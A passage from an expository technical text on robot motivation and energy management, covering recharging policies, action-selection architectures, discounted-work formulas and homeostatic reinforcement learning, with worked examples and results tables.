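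Steels's original controller ran six simple behaviours at once, including driving forward, avoiding obstacles and turning towards each kind of light, and added up their effects on the wheels rather than multiplying deficits by cues. One rule pushed the wheel speed towards a set value, while another reduced it in proportion to the energy available at the charger. The robot therefore stopped at the charger when there was power and left when the battery was full or the power dropped. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* explains that nobody programmed the robots to fight the lamps. A robot drove towards the light, hit the box, backed away because of the contact and then turned back towards the light, repeating this until the lamp dimmed, so it hit stronger lamps more times.

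With two robots in the arena, one charged while the other pushed the boxes. When the second ran low, it shoved the first out of the station and took its place. Each robot checked how much energy was available while it recharged, then worked harder in the next round if there had been too little, or less hard if there had been plenty. According to Steels, the robots came to time their turns almost optimally without a programmed schedule.

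Then one robot began to work half as much as the other, which came close to collapse. Both had the same hardware and software, and Steels traces the difference to chance. If one robot happened to push the boxes less effectively, the other found less energy at the station and worked harder. The first then found more energy and worked even less, so the gap kept growing. Each robot adjusted only the balance between its own work and its own charge, which did not keep the division of labour equal.

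The arena is good evidence that a robot can balance work and refuelling without any central comparison. It is weaker evidence about needs with no common unit, because its designers had made energy the common unit. Constructor University describes the work as "paid in energy", and dimming a lamp had no other use to the robots. The can collector, by contrast, gains no charge from picking up a can on an office floor. *Discovering the competitors* (1996), Steels's follow-up, tested in simulation whether a robot could find out the value of this work by itself. The robot had to discover that it needed to fight the competitors to stay viable.

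### The rule against four rivals

Spier and McFarland tested the product rule more directly in 1997, in simulations with two resources. They compared the rule with four alternatives while varying how far the agent could sense and how the resources were distributed. The assessments in the table combine Spier's conclusion with Wawerla's reading of the published graphs.

| Strategy | How the agent chose | Result |
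| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue and deficit | Took the resource with the larger product | Very good in every environment |
| Nearest first | Took whatever was closest | Remarkably good for such a simple rule |
| Largest deficit | Took what it lacked most, and searched if none was in view | Generally poor |
| Lowest predicted cost | Took the resource that promised the lowest total of squared deficits | Generally poor |
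| Lowest predicted cost, or nearest | As above, but took the closest resource if the one it needed was out of view | About as good as cue and deficit, and better in one environment |

The last strategy won in the environment with 20 scattered resources and an agent that could not sense far. It also usually did better than taking the nearest resource.

The fourth strategy did surprisingly badly, given that it looks the most thorough. For each resource, the agent predicted both deficits after the trip, including what it would lose on the way and how much consuming one resource would add to the other deficit, then squared the results and added them. The product rule includes none of these predictions. The fifth strategy used the same calculation and did well, and it differed only in what the agent did when the resource it needed was out of sight. This suggests that the prediction was sound and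 that searching caused the poor results. The largest-deficit strategy, which also made the agent search for resources it could not see, had the same weakness.

Taking the nearest resource worked well, which supports this explanation. Much of the benefit in these environments came from using what was at hand. The cue makes the product rule favor nearby resources too, while the deficit stops it from ignoring an urgent need. But the simulated agent consumed both resources and could replenish itself with either, so the results don't show how well the rule works when one of the two needs is a job, as it is for the can collector.

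### Priorities and competing behaviours

A designer can avoid the comparison by fixing an order of priority. In the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986, separate layers of control each handle a task such as avoiding objects or exploring, and one layer can override another. If charging always comes first, the designer doesn't have to convert watt-hours into cans. But under a strict order, no number of cans can outweigh even a tiny energy deficit, so the robot would return to the charger after every metre. In practice, the designer has charging take over only when the battery falls below a threshold, which brings back the vacuum cleaner's problem in the corridor.

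In 1989, the computer scientist Pattie Maes proposed that behaviours should compete for control of the robot. Each behaviour in her network has an activation level, which rises when the behaviour would serve a current goal or suits the situation. Behaviours also pass activation to one another. If the robot must reach the charger before it can plug in, the plugging-in behaviour passes activation to the one that drives there. A behaviour that would undo a goal already achieved loses activation. The most active behaviour that the robot can carry out takes control once its activation passes a threshold. Priorities can therefore change from moment to moment, although the designer still sets how strongly goals and sensor readings affect activation.

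Tyrrell tested Maes's network in a detailed simulation of an animal's life, alongside older theories such as the biologist Konrad Lorenz's hydraulic model, in which motivation builds up like water in a tank. He found shortcomings in the existing methods and drew up requirements for a better one. One requirement was that the mechanism should choose only among actual actions, such as moving in a particular direction, without first choosing between activities such as feeding and drinking.

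In one of Tyrrell's illustrations, an animal has a food source of value 0.8 to the west, and food and water of value 0.6 each to the east. If we treat these values as cues and set both deficits to 0.5, multiplying cue by deficit gives 0.40 for the western food and 0.30 for each eastern resource. An animal that picks the strongest single need goes west, but one that adds the products in each direction goes east, where the total is 0.60. The squared cost function supports adding the products, because an action that reduces two deficits lowers the cost by the sum of the two effects. By the same reasoning, the can collector should subtract something from the work product for the charge that working uses up, which the simple product rule does not do.

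Of the existing designs in Tyrrell's simulation, an extended version of Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton's design performed best. It lets all the available information influence the final choice. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* compares it with a design that attends to only part of the information at a time, and argues for the selective design because a system that has to take everything into account becomes too complex. *Assessing the performance of different behavior selection architectures* tested agents with fixed thresholds, agents in which the strongest need won outright and agents that combined votes for each action. In a large virtual world, all three had advantages and disadvantages. The voting agents were also very sensitive to differences in how quickly resources satisfied needs.

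### Who sets the exchange rate?

The numbers in the worked example depend on what the designer counted as a deficit of 1, even though they look like measurements. For the battery, the obvious choice was no charge at all, but for the cans the designer picked 30. With the squared cost and deficits of 0.6 for energy and 0.3 for work, lowering the energy deficit by 0.01 is worth as much as lowering the work deficit by 0.02, so one watt-hour is worth 0.6 of a can.

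If the designer had picked 60 cans instead, the same nine cans would be a deficit of 0.15, and one watt-hour would be worth 2.4 cans, four times as many as before. The work product would fall to 0.075 or, if the designer also rescaled the cue to match, to 0.0375. Both are below the energy product of 0.12, so the robot would recharge instead of working, although nothing about the robot or the office had changed. The designer could get the same result by leaving the scale alone and counting the squared energy deficit twice. Nothing in the state space favours one version over another, so the value judgement comes from the designer's cost function.

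For vital needs such as charge and temperature, a designer can set part of a common scale by defining a deficit of 1 as the point at which the robot stops. But equal deficits can carry very different dangers, since a motor halfway to overheating may have two minutes left while a battery halfway to empty may have two hours. The chance of breaking down within the next hour would be a better common unit for these two needs, though it still would not cover the cans, which carry no such risk.

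McFarland's comparison between natural selection and the market, which he drew for the night watchman, offers a reply to this objection. An animal's exchange rate between feeding and watching for predators is not a matter of taste, because animals that get it badly wrong leave fewer descendants. Similarly, a can-collecting robot whose battery keeps running out in corridors loses its customers. Wawerla writes in his abstract that biology commonly judges such decisions by reproductive success, while his thesis uses economic success.

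McFarland and Spier made the idea concrete by giving money its own axis. Their robot earns money by working and may have to pay for its energy, so wages and the price of electricity determine how much charge its work can buy. The robot cannot keep operating if its basic cycle of working, finding energy and refuelling keeps moving it towards a lethal limit. But the price of electricity is a poor guide to what a watt-hour is worth to a robot stranded at the far end of a building, so someone still has to choose how steeply the penalty for low charge should rise as the battery empties.

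The reply is a good answer to the charge that any cost function is as good as any other. It does not show that the state space contains the exchange rate, because natural selection and the market both act on that rate from outside the state space. They also favour different behaviour. A buyer who can replace the can collector cheaply may prefer one that works until it breaks, whereas natural selection favours an early death only if the animal leaves more descendants that way. Both reward behaviour under past conditions, so two cost functions that lead to the same choices in an ordinary office would do equally well there, but might lead to different choices the first time the charger moved.

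The can collector itself cannot correct such a mistake. Like the night watchman, it chooses by its own comparison, but it cannot check whether a watt-hour is worth 0.6 of a can.

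## When to stop working and recharge

The rule that multiplies each deficit by its cue is based only on the present moment, so it ignores the time and energy needed to switch activities. Driving to the charger and back takes the same time and energy whether the robot charges for a minute or an hour. A robot that switches whenever one need slightly outweighs another will therefore use much of its time and energy on repeated trips.

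Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, simulated a robot for which we can calculate how trips to the charger reduce working time. It represents Chatterbox, a small wheeled robot from Simon Fraser University in Canada with a battery of about 2.8 ampere-hours. The simulated robot charges at 2 amperes, draws 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, and takes 85 seconds to drive between the charger and the work. A round trip lasts 170 seconds, and the robot needs another 170 seconds at the charger to replace the energy it used on the way. If it charges for 200 seconds, the last 30 provide enough energy for 15 seconds of work, and it spends 4 per cent of its time working. If it fills the battery, which takes 84 minutes, it can work for about 40 minutes and spends 32 per cent of its time working.

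### Persistence and the basic cycle

A robot may leave the charger as soon as it has gained a little energy, lose that energy, and turn back. The roboticists O'Brien and Arkin call this rapid switching "behavior dithering" in *Adapting to Environmental Dynamics with an Artificial Circadian System*. Some designers prevent it by letting the active behaviour suppress competing ones. O'Brien and Arkin instead gave each behaviour a minimum running time. Their simulated solar-powered farm robot monitored plants for insect pests for at least 30 minutes at a time and charged for at least three hours at a time.

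A minimum running time stops the dithering, but the designer has to guess the right length. If clouds arrive 20 minutes into a charging session, the farm robot still has to keep charging for the full three hours. O'Brien and Arkin reduced this risk by giving the robot weather forecasts to compare the next three hours of sunlight with other periods in the coming day. With forecasts, it collected energy about 10 per cent faster while charging. On one day it began to charge early, in weaker sun and with a fuller battery than the robot without forecasts, because it predicted worse weather later.

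To work out how long a robot should persist, we need to score a whole round of activity. McFarland and Spier did this with their basic cycle, which plots the robot's energy and money over one round. The path may not end where it began. For example, a robot that makes a profit starts the next round with more money. Wawerla noticed that this cycle includes the search for fuel but not the trip back to work, when the robot can neither earn nor refuel. His version has four stages, including one for each direction of travel, and each stage has its own duration and rates of energy use and reward.

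Wawerla also objects that a basic cycle describes behaviour without producing it. The cycle still gives a designer a quantity to maximise, the work done in one cycle divided by the cycle's total time. Under steady conditions, the robot returns to nearly the same state after each cycle, so the best cycle to follow stays the same.

A robot can use the same measure to decide when to leave a job that gets harder as it goes on. As the can collector clears a floor, the remaining cans lie further apart and it picks up fewer per minute. The biologist Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that an animal does best to leave a patch of food when its rate of intake there falls to its average for the whole habitat, including travel time. If the can collector averages two cans a minute over the day, it should leave a floor once it finds fewer than two a minute. Longer trips between floors lower that average, so the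 robot stays longer on each floor, without needing a preset time limit.

Wawerla found this result, known as the marginal value theorem, hard to apply directly. The robot finds cans one at a time, so after 30 seconds without finding one, it cannot tell whether the floor is nearly empty or it has been unlucky. The long-run average is also meant to guide the robot's decision about when to leave a floor, but that average depends on when the robot left earlier floors.

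### Three recharging policies

In 2007, Wawerla and his supervisor, Richard Vaughan, compared three ways of deciding when to recharge, and the thesis repeats the comparison in full. Their model was a robot boat that measures plankton in a lake. It has to visit a series of sites in a set order as quickly as possible, and it can recharge at one station in a known place. It also has solar cells, which work anywhere but only while the boat stands still.

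Under the fixed threshold, the boat goes to the charger whenever its charge drops below what it would need to get there from the most distant site. Under the adaptive threshold, it checks before each leg whether it can reach the next site and then the charger, and goes straight to the charger only if it cannot.

The rate-maximising policy compares recharging on the present leg with recharging on later ones. For each leg the boat could reach on its remaining charge, the software calculates the net energy a detour to the charger would gain and divides it by the time the detour would take. The boat recharges now if the present leg offers the best rate. Otherwise it carries on and repeats the calculation at the next site.

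The table shows how long each policy took on one route of five sites, and then its average error against the best possible plan in 83,300 simulated trials with 20 sites each. I have read the errors as percentages, which fits Wawerla's figures for longer routes. The last column covers trials in which the boat's estimates of its driving costs were wrong by up to 70 per cent.

| Policy | Time on the five-site route | Average error, 20 sites | Average error with wrong cost estimates |
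| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold | 6,955 s | 47.5% | 70.6% |
| Adaptive threshold | 5,742 s | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Rate-maximising | 4,544 s | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Best possible plan | 4,446 s | 0 | 0 |

On the five-site route, the boat with the fixed threshold recharged after every site because it always had to hold enough charge for the worst case. The adaptive threshold avoided most of these trips, but the boat recharged too early, so it ran low again and spent a long time on solar power near the end. The rate-maximising boat went one leg later and reached the charger with an empty battery, so it took on more energy for the same detour and did not need to stop again before the finish. On routes of 1,000 sites, where nobody could compute the best plan, the rate-maximising method did 14 per cent better than the adaptive threshold and 55 per cent better than the fixed one.

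The rate-maximising boat needed its solar cells to reach the charger on the five-site route and would have been stranded without them. The comparison is good evidence that a robot should look more than one leg ahead, but a robot with no second source of power would need a larger reserve and would probably gain less.

In a further test on four regular route patterns, the rate-maximising policy's average error stayed between 0.2 and 1.1. The fixed threshold's error ranged from about 40 to 170, depending on the pattern and the charger's location. Wawerla's conclusion that regular routes made no difference therefore holds for the rate-maximising policy but not for the fixed threshold.

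Both kinds of threshold are still in use. *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (Gargani, Frosi and Matteucci, 2026) describes an outdoor maintenance robot that breaks off its route and docks when its energy runs low. In tests in five real outdoor areas, it swept between 93.1 and 96.1 per cent of the ground it had planned to cover. The survey *Coverage Path Planning* (2026) describes the adaptive version, in which a robot returns to base as soon as it lacks the energy to reach its next target and still get back. After recharging, it resumes where it left off. These rules keep a robot from getting stranded, which is often the main concern, though they may reduce its working time.

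### When later work is worth less

A robot that maximises its long-run rate of work has no reason to prefer working this hour to working the next, as long as the average stays the same, but its owner may. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that we can wait a day or two for geological observations from Mars, but not for the rescue of trapped miners. In their 2008 model, a second of work done t seconds from now is worth β^t, where β is slightly less than 1. With β = 0.9997, work done about 39 minutes from now is worth half as much as work done now.

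Because future work is discounted, work done now is worth more than the same work after a recharge, so the robot should keep working until it has just enough charge to reach the charger. The only other option worth considering is to use that remaining charge for work too and never recharge.

How long the robot should charge takes more calculation. Suppose that it has a single job to do and starts at the charger with an empty battery. Let τr be the charging time, τd the travel time in one direction and τw the working time. Each second of charging pays for k1 seconds of work, and each second of driving uses up the energy for k2 seconds of work. At 2 amperes for charging and driving and 4 for working, both are 0.5. The robot can then work for

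τw = k1 × τr − 2 × k2 × τd

It starts work after τr + τd seconds. Adding up β^t over the working time gives the total value of the job:

R = β^(τr + τd) × (1 − β^τw) ÷ (−ln β)

To find the best charging time, consider one more second at the charger. It delays the whole session by a second, which amounts to losing a second of work at the start and gaining one at the end. If work at the start is worth 1 per second, work at the end is worth β^τw, so the delay costs 1 − β^τw. The extra charge also pays for k1 more seconds at the end, worth k1 × β^τw. Charging is worthwhile until the cost catches up with the benefit:

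1 − β^τw = k1 × β^τw, and therefore β^τw = 1 ÷ (k1 + 1)

This fixes the length of the working session. Putting it into the equation for τw gives Wawerla and Vaughan's formula for the charging time:

τr = [log_β(1/(k1 + 1)) + 2 × τd × k2] ÷ k1

With k1 = 0.5, the robot should stop when a second of work is worth two thirds of what it was worth at the start of the session. If β is 0.9997, it reaches that point after about 1,351 seconds. Adding 85 for the energy used in driving and dividing by 0.5 gives a charging time of about 2,873 seconds, or 48 minutes. The best charging time in the simulation was 2,880 seconds.

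This leaves the battery only 57 per cent full, so a larger battery would not help. If the job were farther away, the robot would need more charge for the trip, but the working session would still last 1,351 seconds.

### Shorter charges for repeated work

If the robot has to keep returning to work, a longer charge also delays every later session. Wawerla and Vaughan found no simple formula for this case, so they calculated the total value for each possible charging time. The resolution of a real robot's charge gauge would leave fewer than 3,000 values to try. They calculated a best time of 1,219 seconds, about a quarter of a full charge, while the best time in the simulation was 1,170 seconds. They attributed the 4 per cent difference to travel times, which varied by up to six seconds, and to the small reserve the robot carried in case a trip took longer.

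The next table applies their equations to five charging times, again with β = 0.9997. The last column compares the discounted value of all the work the robot would ever do with the best value it could achieve.

| Charging time | Work per session | Share of time spent working | Discounted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 s | 15 s | 4% | 17% |
| 600 s | 215 s | 22% | 88% |
| 1,219 s | 525 s | 27% | 100% |
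| 2,873 s | 1,351 s | 31% | 83% |
| 5,040 s (full) | 2,435 s | 32% | 55% |

A robot that fills its battery does the most work per hour, but its owner waits 84 minutes for the first session and values the result at little more than half the maximum. Maximising work per hour and maximising value to the owner therefore require different charging behaviour. Very short charges are bad for both, because the robot spends nearly all its time driving and replacing the energy it used to drive.

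Wawerla and Vaughan write that roboticists had generally assumed a robot should recharge completely at every opportunity. Kumar, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints*, also find that this can be a mistake, even without discounting work. They consider a delivery drone that must minimize the average completion time of a batch of trips. If docking takes no time, the drone should charge only until it has enough energy for the next trip, because every extra minute on the charger delays all the remaining deliveries.

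A fixed docking time changes the answer. Suppose a drone with an empty battery has two trips to make, and docking takes three minutes. Each trip lasts a minute and uses as much charge as the drone gains in a minute of charging. If the drone docks before each trip, it finishes them at minutes 5 and 10. If it docks once and charges for both, it finishes them at minutes 6 and 7, and the average finishing time falls from 7.5 minutes to 6.5. So the drone has to choose which trips will share a charge. Kumar and colleagues prove that this choice makes 24 of their 32 versions of the problem strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method can guarantee the best schedule quickly once there are many trips. Their drone also knows every trip in advance, while the can collector doesn't know its jobs ahead of time.

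### Working until the battery is flat

The energy the simulated robot reserves for the trip back to the charger could power another 42.5 seconds of work. The robot should keep this reserve only if everything it could gain after recharging is worth more than those seconds are now. With β = 0.9997 and a charging time of 1,219 seconds, all later sessions together are worth about 1.3 times as much as the first. The extra 42.5 seconds are worth only 7 per cent of the first session, so the robot should go back.

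As β falls, the value of all future work falls faster than the value of the extra seconds. The two options are equal when β is about 0.9979, which means work loses half its value every five and a half minutes. If the robot charges for the time given by the single-job formula, about 556 seconds at this β, the extra work and all its future work are each worth about 17 per cent of the first session. Below this β, the robot earns more by working until its battery is flat and never returning to charge. Wawerla and Vaughan simulated both policies for values of β between 0.985 and 0.9999, and the results closely matched the prediction.

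Each further second of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so the comparison has the same result after every session. A robot with good reason to recharge once therefore has good reason to recharge every time. Wawerla likens the choice to the difference between animals that breed many times and those, like the Pacific salmon, that breed once and die.

Natural selection produced the salmon's strategy, whereas the robot's owner, its designer or a market sets β. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that the owner can adjust β to tune the robot's behaviour. If the owner changes β from 0.997 to 0.999, the same robot with the same battery goes back to the charger instead of running flat. They also say that the owner and the rational robot are indifferent to how long the robot lasts, which they regard as a key difference between robots and animals. The robot decides when to recharge but not how much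 its work is worth, and its survival matters only because it lets the robot do more work.

The model also leaves out the price of replacing the robot. An owner who would have to buy a new one could subtract its price from the value of running flat, and the robot would then return to the charger at some lower values of β too. If someone would carry the flat robot back to its dock, running flat might be worthwhile even at higher values of β. Either change could reverse the robot's decision while its surroundings and charge stayed the same.

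A robot may not even decide for itself when to recharge. If the rates and distances never change, an engineer can solve the equations once and program the robot to charge for 1,219 seconds each time. That robot would have no more motivational autonomy than the vacuum cleaner with its fixed threshold. It would have more if it measured its own travel times and energy use and recalculated the charging time when they changed. Wawerla and Vaughan note that a robot could easily measure these quantities, but they held the average rates constant in their experiments.

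### Longer deployments

Their model also assumes that the robot knows the distance to the charger and that its battery charges at a constant speed until full. They identify the constant speed as a simplification, since the real rate depends on the temperature, the battery's chemistry and how full it already is. If a battery charges more slowly as it nears full, the robot has another reason to leave the charger early. Kumar and colleagues also assume a constant charging speed and have not tested their schedules on a physical battery.

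Energy use is not constant either. *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities* (2026) describes a planner that assigns tasks to teams of robots. Its battery model includes the current a robot draws while idle and accounts for batteries draining disproportionately fast at high currents. A robot that works harder to finish sooner may therefore get less work out of each charge, so k1 depends on how the robot does the job.

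A battery's capacity also changes over months. *ALFRED* (2026) describes a plant-monitoring field robot that runs on two batteries. Around December 2025, one of them degraded so badly that a charge lasted only about half an hour. The robot could then complete roughly five of a full survey's 33 passes per charge, and a survey that had taken one day took three. Its makers got a new battery and a portable generator. Such wear can also strand a robot that recharges at a threshold of 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of a worn battery may not be enough to get back to the charger.

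Charging causes some of this wear. According to *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025), fast charging ages a battery, and so does leaving it idle at a high level of charge. The paper's planner therefore considers charging rate, charging time and idle time together. A robot that charges fast and then sits idle with a full battery ages it in both ways. A slow charge that ends just before the next job would be better for the battery, but the robot would have to know when that job will come.

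When several robots share a charger, a robot that picks the best charging time for itself might leave the others waiting with low batteries. In *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) plan for the whole fleet at once. Their method decides which robot does which task, when and how fast each one charges, and who uses the charger, while spreading wear across the batteries. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), the robots share a charging station that travels with them, so their distance to it changes during the mission.

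The review *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that on long underwater missions, propulsion, sensing and computation all draw on the same limited energy supply, so a robot has to plan its samples, route and speed together. It might slow down to save energy for one more measurement, skip the measurement and arrive sooner, or use less energy on computation and risk a worse route.

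## Priorities that are learned instead of programmed

A designer who doesn't know how much priority to give a robot's energy supply can let the robot learn which behaviour keeps it running. Luc Steels tried this with robots like those he had used in the Brussels arena. A robot varied its behaviour and kept any new behaviour that raised its energy level. For example, it would keep fighting the lamps only if doing so left it with more charge than before.

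Andreas Birk, a roboticist from the same laboratory, objected that the energy level changes too slowly to avert danger. If the can collector wedges itself against a desk with its motors straining, the battery reading may take minutes to fall noticeably, and by then the motors may have burned out. A slow signal also makes it hard to tell which behaviour helped. A robot with more charge at noon than at eleven may have done a dozen things in that hour, only one of which raised the charge.

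Reinforcement learning offers a way to assign the credit. The robot receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In a common version called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every action it corrects that estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose turning towards the charger brings no immediate reward, but the best next action has an estimated value of 0.5. If the old estimate for turning is 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.045. Over many trips, the value of charging spreads back to the steps that lead to it.

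This doesn't answer Birk's objection about danger. A robot whose reward depends only on charge still learns nothing from a hot motor until the charge falls. The reward has to depend on every variable that could disable the robot.

### Reward as a fall in total drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed such a reward for animals. They start from a state space like McFarland and Houston's, in which each internal variable has an ideal value, or set point. Total drive, D, measures how far the present state lies from the point where every variable is ideal:

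D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present value of the first variable and h₁* is its ideal value. The exponents n and m are free parameters. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

reward = D before − D after

Learning by trial and error from this reward is called homeostatic reinforcement learning. For the can collector, the energy and work deficits again range from 0 to 1, and both exponents are 2. The table gives the reward for three actions, whose effects are invented but plausible.

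| Deficits before (energy, work) | Action | Deficits after | Drive | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.3 | Charge while cans pile up | 0.2, 0.4 | From 0.67 to 0.45 | +0.22 |
| 0.6, 0.3 | Clear every can | 0.7, 0 | From 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.03 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | Clear every can | 0.2, 0 | From 0.32 to 0.20 | +0.12 |

Clearing the floor earns a reward when the battery is nearly full and a small punishment when it is low. The designer hasn't written a rule about when to work, so the robot has to try both actions in both situations. Its priorities are the reward estimates it learns from those trials.

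Like the squared cost, the exponents can make the same reduction worth more when the deficit is larger. If n equals m and the robot has only one deficit, reducing it by 0.1 always earns a reward of 0.1, whatever its starting size. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n to be greater than m, and m to be greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, reducing a lone energy deficit from 0.6 to 0.5 earns 0.11, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns only 0.03. Food is likewise worth more to a hungrier animal. A second need also makes the first less rewarding to satisfy. If the robot also has a work deficit of 0.6, reducing the energy deficit from 0.6 to 0.5 earns 0.07 instead of 0.11. The plain sum of squares from the product rule has no such effect.

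Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that a robot which maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the ideal state. They prove it for continuous time. For actions taken one at a time, it follows from adding up the rewards. Each drive value after the first appears twice in the sum, once as the state after an action and once as the state before the next, so the total comes to

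total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive, D₀, is fixed. The only way to raise the total is to keep the later drives low.

The result depends on γ being less than 1. Suppose one plan lowers the can collector's drive from 0.5 straight to 0.2, where it stays. Another raises the drive to 0.95, close to a flat battery, before lowering it to 0.2. Without discounting, both plans earn 0.3, because only the start and end values count. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 0.3 but the second earns 0.225, so the robot prefers the safer plan. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount the future.

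A very low γ also causes a problem, because the robot uses charge on the way to a distant charger and its drive rises before it falls. If γ is close to 0, the robot takes only the rise into account and stays where it is. It still minimises its discounted deviations, as the proof shows, but those sums include almost nothing beyond the next few moments.

Defining reward as a fall in drive also removes an incentive to waste charge and refill, which a robot could have if it were rewarded for every watt-hour it took in. With drive reduction, the penalty for wasting charge is at least as large as the reward for replacing it. However, a robot that runs flat and never acts again receives no further reward, so its total is the same as if it had stayed at its last drive level for ever. A designer who considers a dead robot worse than one that is permanently low on charge has to add a separate penalty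 for running flat.

Such a learner can also act before any deficit appears. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the signal had come to trigger a warming response before the ethanol could take effect. The simulated agents, which could respond to the signal or do nothing, learned the same habit because it kept their temperature closer to normal. In the same way, a solar-powered robot could learn to charge when the barometer falls, without anyone programming a rule about weather.

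*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* later extended the theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's current state, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied the approach to eating over longer periods.

### Agents that learn which need comes first

In robotics, the idea is older than Keramati and Gutkin's proof. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) represented a robot's possibly conflicting goals as drives, kept their levels comparable and let their priorities change during the robot's lifetime. The drives supplied rewards for standard learning methods. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues later wrote in *Hedonic Value* that scarcity of a resource strengthened the related drive in this system, which could improve the robot's adaptation. Spier's ambient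 cue has the opposite effect, so Konidaris and Barto's approach is safer when the scarce resource is battery charge.

Cos and colleagues tested a simulated agent that needed food, rest and something to interact with. They called the third need curiosity. The agent wandered until it met an object, then chose to eat, shelter or interact. Each round started from a random internal state and ended when all three needs were nearly satisfied. The researchers ran 20 simulations in each of three worlds.

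| World | What objects offered | Average actions per round after learning | Learned priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | Every object suited all three actions | 11 | Mostly the largest need |
| Abundant | All objects suited interaction, half suited eating and half shelter | 18 | Mostly the largest need |
| Scarce | Each object suited one action only, and objects were rarer | 26 | Mostly whatever was at hand |

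In the ideal world, the agent's choices eventually matched a largest-need-first rule 72 per cent of the time, up from about 20 per cent at the start. In the abundant world, the figure was about 65 per cent. A perfect match was impossible because the agent picked a fifth of its actions at random to explore. In the scarce world, it learned to use whatever the nearest object offered. Both policies resemble strategies that Spier and McFarland had programmed by hand, but the same learning program learned one or the other depending on the world.

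The cause of the difference is less clear. Cos and colleagues divided the improvement in the agent's deficits by the deficit that remained, then multiplied the result by a factor they set for each world according to how often objects appeared. The scarce and abundant worlds therefore differed both in what they contained and in how the agent scored its experiences, and the researchers did not run a comparison agent with a fixed reward. They write that scarcity magnified the reward tenfold, but their formula gives a factor of 0.91 in the scarce world and 0.53 in the ideal one, which is less than double.

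Their formula also falls outside Keramati and Gutkin's proof. If we ignore the scarcity factor, an agent loses 0.5 when it lets a deficit grow from 0.1 to 0.2, but gains 1 when it brings the deficit back down. It could therefore gain reward overall by letting a deficit grow slightly and then correcting it. The agent had little chance to exploit this because each round stopped once its needs were nearly satisfied, but a robot that ran for months might learn to do so.

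In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) examined how an agent's energy use affects what it learns. The agent was simulated on a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. Its only need was energy, with a set point of 30 on a scale up to 50. A slow agent used 0.1 units per step, a regular one 1 and a fast one 3. The researchers trained each version for 25,000 episodes of up to 5,000 steps.

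When the four stations supplied 1, 2, 3 and 4 units per step, each agent came to prefer a different one. The slow agent stayed mostly near the weakest station, the regular agent spent the most time at the 2-unit station, and the fast agent stayed inside the strongest. In another version, every station supplied 3 units. The fast agent used charge as quickly as it gained it, so it could not recover a deficit whatever it learned, and in tests it usually stayed below its set point.

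The agent in this experiment has only one need, so it can learn where and how long to charge, but not how to rank charging against something else. Berto and colleagues had earlier studied agents with several needs. They report that an agent that considered long-term rewards balanced its needs, while one that considered only the short term favoured a single need to its own disadvantage.

In the 2023 study, the reward depended on how far the agent was from its set point at each step, not on how much that gap had shrunk. The agent lost a full point for every unit below the set point and half a point for every unit above it. An agent far below its set point can therefore score better by running flat than by staying charged. Suppose the fast agent sits in a 3-unit station, 20 units below its set point. With the study's discount factor (γ) of 0.9, staying there forever scores −200. Walking away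 and running flat four steps later scores about −92, if nothing counts after the end. Berto and colleagues' fast agent learned to stay in the stations anyway, but the reward formula did not guarantee that it would.

### Pleasure as a change in the weights

Some designers give robots an internal signal, modelled on pleasure or another emotion, that changes how much weight the robot gives to a need or resource. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers on emotion in learning agents. It treats homeostasis as one source of such signals and comparing events with the agent's expectations and goals as another. The signals can affect what the agent learns or what it does at the moment.

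Berto and colleagues added pleasure to the reward in half of their 12 experiments. Each station had a fixed pleasure value between 1 and 4, unrelated to how much energy it supplied. They report that pleasure changed the slow agent's behaviour most, and that agents ignored it when their survival was at risk. The size of the bonus relative to the penalty for low charge may explain this. An agent 3 units short of charge at the most pleasant station scores −3 + 4 = 1, the same as an agent in perfect balance in an empty square. When the battery is nearly flat, the penalty approaches 30, so a bonus of 4 makes little difference.

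Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used pleasure without any reinforcement learning. Their Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to keep up its energy and hydration by "consuming" red and green balls. If both deficits started at 20 and it consumed nothing, it "died" after three minutes and 20 seconds. It acted on the stronger of two motivations:

motivation = deficit + deficit × a × cue

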